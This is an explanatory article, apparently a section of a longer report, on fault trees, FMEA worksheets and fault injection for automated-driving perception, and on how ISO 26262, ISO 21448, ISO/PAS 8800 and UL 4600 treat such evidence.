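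For the pedestrian example, a combined analysis could limit the fault tree to "brakes fail" and "not detected". A Bayesian network would supply the 0.12% probability of "not detected", and fault injection would test whether the car brakes when only one sensor misses the pedestrian. Reviewers could still read the tree, and the assumptions about hard scenes would be in one place, where analysts could correct them using new test data.

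## How do these methods relate to FMEA and safety standards?

FMEA, a table-based analysis that starts from individual parts, began in the US military in 1949, according to *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018). Ford adapted it for cars, and the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an association of North American carmakers and suppliers, consolidated the car version in 1993.

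*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Secci and Ceccarelli, 2020) divides an FMEA into four stages: listing the ways the system can fail, confirming the causes and effects of each, ranking the failures by risk, and acting on the worst. The result is a worksheet with a row for each failure mode.

### One row of the worksheet

The row below is for a car's fusion module, which combines camera and lidar data and gives each obstacle a class, such as "pedestrian". The entries and ratings are invented. (FMEA calls any wrong behaviour of a part a failure mode. For the car as a whole, this one is an error.)

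| Column | What the team writes there | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What the part should do | Give each tracked obstacle a class |
| Failure mode | How the part can go wrong | Fused obstacle class lost for one frame |
| Effect | What follows for the next part, the car and people | Planner treats a pedestrian as an unknown object; car may brake late and hit them |
| Severity (S) | How bad the worst effect is | 10 |
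| Cause | What produces the failure mode | Bit flip; camera and lidar disagree about a half-hidden pedestrian |
| Occurrence (O) | How often the cause is likely to arise | 4 |
| Current controls | What prevents or reveals the problem | Error-correcting memory; tests on labelled recordings |
| Detection (D) | How likely the controls are to miss it | 3 |
| Recommended action | What to change | Keep the last known class for a few frames |

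All three ratings run from 1 to 10, and a higher number is worse. Teams traditionally multiplied them to get the risk priority number:

RPN = S × O × D = 10 × 4 × 3 = 120

A wrong dashboard icon with ratings of 4, 5 and 6 also scores 120, although it is very unlikely to kill anyone. In 2019 AIAG and VDA, the German car industry's association, published a joint handbook that replaced the RPN with an action priority. The team looks up the three ratings in a table that gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. The lost class gets a high priority and the dashboard icon a low one. This corrects the ranking, but the ratings still depend on the team's judgement.

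In a design FMEA, the detection rating concerns tests before release. The 2019 handbook has a separate supplement for problems that arise while customers are driving. Teams using it rate how well the car or its driver would notice the problem in time.

### From the worksheet to the injector

A finished FMEA worksheet can be used as a list of faults to inject. For FADE, the tool that compares runs with and without sensor faults, Tian and colleagues went through each sensor part by part, dividing the camera into lens, body, colour filter, image sensor and image processor. They gave each fault an example from real traffic, such as a bumpy road that tilts the camera. Possenti and colleagues report that FADE's list builds on Secci and Ceccarelli's FMEA of cameras.

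The FMEA worksheet row above specifies the error and its duration but not which frame to corrupt. Corrupting most frames would be harmless. DriveFI found critical faults in only 68 of 7,200 frames. A causal model can therefore be used to identify when to inject a fault already listed in the FMEA.

### From the injector back to the worksheet

Engineers can use fault injection to measure a failure's effect instead of relying on judgment. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) tested a neural network that estimates a car battery's remaining charge from its voltage, current and temperature. The dangerous error is an estimate that is too low, because it can lead to overcharging and overheating.

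The team held one bit of one input at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge and compared the estimates with those from the original data. Testing 62 bits in each of three inputs at both values gave 372 faults. Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors. When bits were held at 0, the temperature readings changed most, but the temperature faults changed the estimates least. An engineer who judged the faults by how much they changed the input would have ranked the temperature faults too high.

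The effect also depended on the battery's charge. The network receives each input scaled to between 0 and 1. Holding the eleventh bit at 1 turns a scaled voltage of 0.4 into 1.6, but it leaves 0.6 unchanged because that bit is already 1. The fault therefore had a noticeable effect only below about 44% charge. An FMEA worksheet with one row for "voltage bit stuck at 1" would need at least two entries under "effect".

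Injection can also check the detection ratings. For the lost obstacle class, a tester can delete the class in a few hundred labelled frames and count how many deletions the release tests reveal. If those tests report only average accuracy, one deletion in 100,000 frames lowers the average by 0.001 percentage points, which nobody will notice. The detection rating should then be close to 10 instead of 3, which raises the RPN from 120 to about 400.

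To test a monitor that runs while the car is driving, the tester injects faults and checks whether the monitor reacts in time. ISO 26262 treats 99% as high diagnostic coverage. If the monitor catches every fault in a random sample of 299 from the fault list, the team can be 95% confident that it catches at least 99% of the faults on that list, in the kinds of scene tested. This result does not apply to faults missing from the list.

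Skoglund and colleagues propose such a monitor for the battery. It is a simple conventional program, sometimes called a safety cage, that blocks the network's output when it could lead to overheating. They leave testing it to future work, so their experiment measures the effects of faults but not whether the monitor detects them. Testing matters because the monitor also relies on voltage and temperature, so a stuck voltage sensor could cause errors in both the network and the monitor.

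### How often is the component wrong?

The occurrence rating is the weakest number in the row. MIL-STD-1629A, the US military's 1980 standard for FMEA, offers a calculation in place of ratings:

C = β × α × λ × t

Here λ is the part's failure rate, α is the share of its failures that take this form, t is the operating time, and β is the probability that the failure mode leads to the stated effect. C is the expected number of times the effect occurs. The standard leaves β to the analyst's judgement, but injection can measure it. Neither FMEA nor injection supplies α × λ for a learned component, because that product depends on how often the car encounters scenes that the network handles badly.

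Multiplying the two can also mislead. Suppose the fusion module loses a pedestrian's class once in 100 hours. In 1% of frames with a pedestrian, the pedestrian is half hidden and close to the car. Losing the class there creates a hazard 10% of the time, compared with 0.05% in other frames. The result depends on when the losses occur:

| | Losses in half-hidden scenes | β | Average time between hazards |
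|---|---|---|---|
| Tester injects at random moments | 1% | 0.15% | 67,000 hours |
| Network loses the class by itself | 50% | 5% | 2,000 hours |

The network tends to make errors in the scenes where they are dangerous, so random injection underestimates β by a factor of more than 30. The team can avoid this by reporting β separately for each kind of scene, but it then also needs an error rate for each kind.

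*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) addresses this gap between perception errors and vehicle failures. It calculates a failure rate for the whole vehicle from perception error rates and the traffic situations the car is expected to meet. The error rates still have to come from driving data with known ground truth. To show with 95% confidence that losses occur less than once in 1,000 hours, a team needs about 3,000 hours of such data without a loss, or 324 million frames at 30 frames a second.

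### Fitting FMEA to learned perception

An FMEA normally considers one failure mode at a time, so the worksheet has no row for a camera and a lidar both missing a pedestrian. A fault tree would show this combination as a minimal cut set. Teams can add rows for failures with a shared cause, as FADE's fault list does for strong light. Possenti and colleagues warn that combinations such as a cracked lens with moisture inside may look like ordinary clutter and be missed by detectors designed for single faults.

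Effects that depend on the scene are a bigger problem. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* says the difficulty for driverless vehicles is finding a complete, or at least representative, set of scenes in which to judge effects. Giving every lost class a severity of 10 would be correct for the worst scene, but useless for setting priorities because every class would have the same severity.

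Traditional failure modes suggest that something has broken, but a trained network can output the wrong class on working hardware. For this reason, Salay, Angus and Czarnecki proposed classification FMEA (CFMEA) in 2019. It treats wrong classes as the failure modes and assesses their risk at different levels of classifier uncertainty. The 2021 survey *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* describes CFMEA as a way to identify failure modes and risk levels in perception models. The number of rows can grow quickly, since ten classes allow 90 ways to mistake one for another. Including distance or duration can add more.

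*The missing link* (2021) offers a way to include the scene in an FMEA row. It defines a misperception as an output that differs from the correct answer for that input, and it groups misperceptions into patterns. Its safety argument considers only the hazardous ones. For example, failing to detect a nearby vehicle may be hazardous, while failing to detect a distant one may be harmless.

The worksheet could then replace "fused obstacle class lost for one frame" with two patterns: "pedestrian within 30 metres loses class for one frame" and "pedestrian within 30 metres loses class for eight frames or more". Each pattern is narrow enough for a single severity rating, and a tester can inject it directly.

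### Language models that draft worksheets

Writing an FMEA takes a lot of expert time, so several teams have tried to automate it. In *Chat-of-Thought* (2025), language-model agents with different expert roles jointly draft FMEAs for industrial equipment. *From Documents to Database* (2025) describes an effort to build collections of failure modes from documents.

*AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review, reports that language models help people write FMEAs faster and suggest new failure modes, but that the models' severity, occurrence and detection ratings are inconsistent and people still have to check the results.

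A language model can draw on decades of manuals and maintenance records for industrial pumps and motors, but no such records exist for a new pedestrian detector. Fault injection would provide an independent test of the model's predictions. A team could have the model draft the effects for 100 FMEA rows, inject all 100 errors and count how many predictions were correct. It could give the same rows to human engineers for comparison.

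### What the safety standards cover

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a car's electrical and electronic systems malfunction. Engineers give each hazard a level from A to D, based on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could control it. The standard recommends more demanding methods at higher levels.

Skoglund and colleagues took fault injection tests from two lists in part 4 of ISO 26262. One list is for showing that the system implements its safety requirements correctly. The other is for showing that safety mechanisms work accurately, cover the relevant failure modes and act in time. Fault injection under the standard therefore mainly tests protections that engineers have already designed, whereas DriveFI searches for errors that get past all of them.

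The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still current. ISO has sent its members a draft of a new Part 6, which covers software, for comment. ISO lists *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* at the ballot stage, with a date of 14 October 2026. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the third edition would not appear until 2027 and would include updates for AI.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that occur without a malfunction. These hazards come from functional insufficiencies, which are limits in what a system can do or gaps in its specification. A triggering condition turns an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. If low sun makes a network miss a pedestrian even though every part is working, the network's weakness is the insufficiency and the low sun is the triggering condition.

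Possenti and colleagues assign hardware, calibration and software faults in sensors mainly to ISO 26262, and fog and glare to ISO 21448. A cracked lens that lets in moisture falls under both. A team can inject the same error, such as a missed pedestrian, in tests for both standards, but it still has to analyse the causes and their rates separately.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It also applies where ISO 21448 does not, for example to an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. Skoglund and colleagues place the trained model under ISO/PAS 8800 but keep the conventional code that prepares its input under ISO 26262. They list fault trees and FMEA among the safety analysis techniques that engineers can reuse or adapt.

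According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), engineers following ISO/PAS 8800 derive requirements for the AI system from the safety requirements already assigned to it, a definition of the inputs it should handle, safety analyses, and insufficiencies discovered in use.

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle has already been translated into error rates for the AI component. They argue that this has not been done for level 3 systems, which drive themselves under some conditions but may prompt a human to take over. The same missing link between error rates and hazards makes the FMEA occurrence column hard to fill in.

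ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full international standard. ISO moved it to the "to be revised" stage on 10 February 2026, just over a year after publication.

UL 4600, from the American standards body UL, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. The latest edition on sale is the third, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). The standard centres on a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines as "a structured argument, supported by evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use. Its scope includes the reliability of the hardware and software needed for machine learning. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), already included long lists of prompts to help developers find what they had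 overlooked.

### Do any of them accept causal evidence?

Of the four documents, ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to these methods. Its introduction proposes "a causal model for understanding the sources of functional insufficiencies" and uses it to derive safety requirements and ways to reduce risk. The contents list places this model under the headings "cause-and-effect chain" and "root cause classes", which suggest that it sorts causes rather than providing equations in which a tester can intervene. The official summaries of the four documents do not name structural causal models or counterfactual tests as required or recognised evidence.

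Developers can still use such evidence. Under ISO 26262, a test counts as fault injection regardless of how the tester chose the fault, and engineers may use methods the standard doesn't list if they justify them. ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 are both based on an argument specific to the product. ISO explains that AI applications vary too much and change too quickly for detailed requirements. A developer can therefore present a causal model as evidence but has to convince the assessor that the model is right.

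A safety case for the lost obstacle class might contain four claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Losing the class for one frame rarely changes what the car does | Paired runs with and without the loss | The simulator may not repeat runs exactly |
| The tests include the most dangerous moments | List of critical frames from a causal model | The graph may lack an arrow |
| A monitor catches longer losses in time | Injected losses of different lengths | Real losses may occur in other scenes |
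| Losses are rare enough in use | Labelled recordings of real driving | Retraining may change the rate |

If the causal model selects a frame for fault injection and the simulated car then hits a pedestrian, the assessor can rely on the simulation without trusting the model. But if the developer argues that the frames the model rejected are safe, that claim depends entirely on the model. It must also be supported by simulations of randomly chosen rejected frames and by injections that check for arrows missing from the causal graph.

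ISO/PAS 8800 has a suitable place for this supporting evidence. ISO's 2024 draft includes an example safety argument for supervised learning with "assurance claim points", where the developer justifies confidence in an assumption, a step of reasoning or a piece of evidence. One such assumption is that the causal graph has no missing arrows, and the developer would support it with the results of the injections that tested the graph.

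Part 8 of ISO 26262 requires developers to assess software tools whose mistakes could let a fault go undetected. A program that decides which faults to leave out of simulation is such a tool, so a developer who uses one would have to show either that it is reliable or that another step would catch its mistakes.

Counterfactual replacement, as in IRCA, applies after a test fails. Skoglund and colleagues describe three steps for errors discovered in testing: estimate the risk, find the root cause and reduce the risk. Replacing module outputs helps with the second step by showing which module to examine. But the root cause may be in the training data or the requirements, and replacing an output cannot show which.

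ISO/PAS 8800 also covers retraining, renewed validation and approval after a car is in use. For the lost obstacle class, all four claims would need to be checked again if the camera network were retrained.
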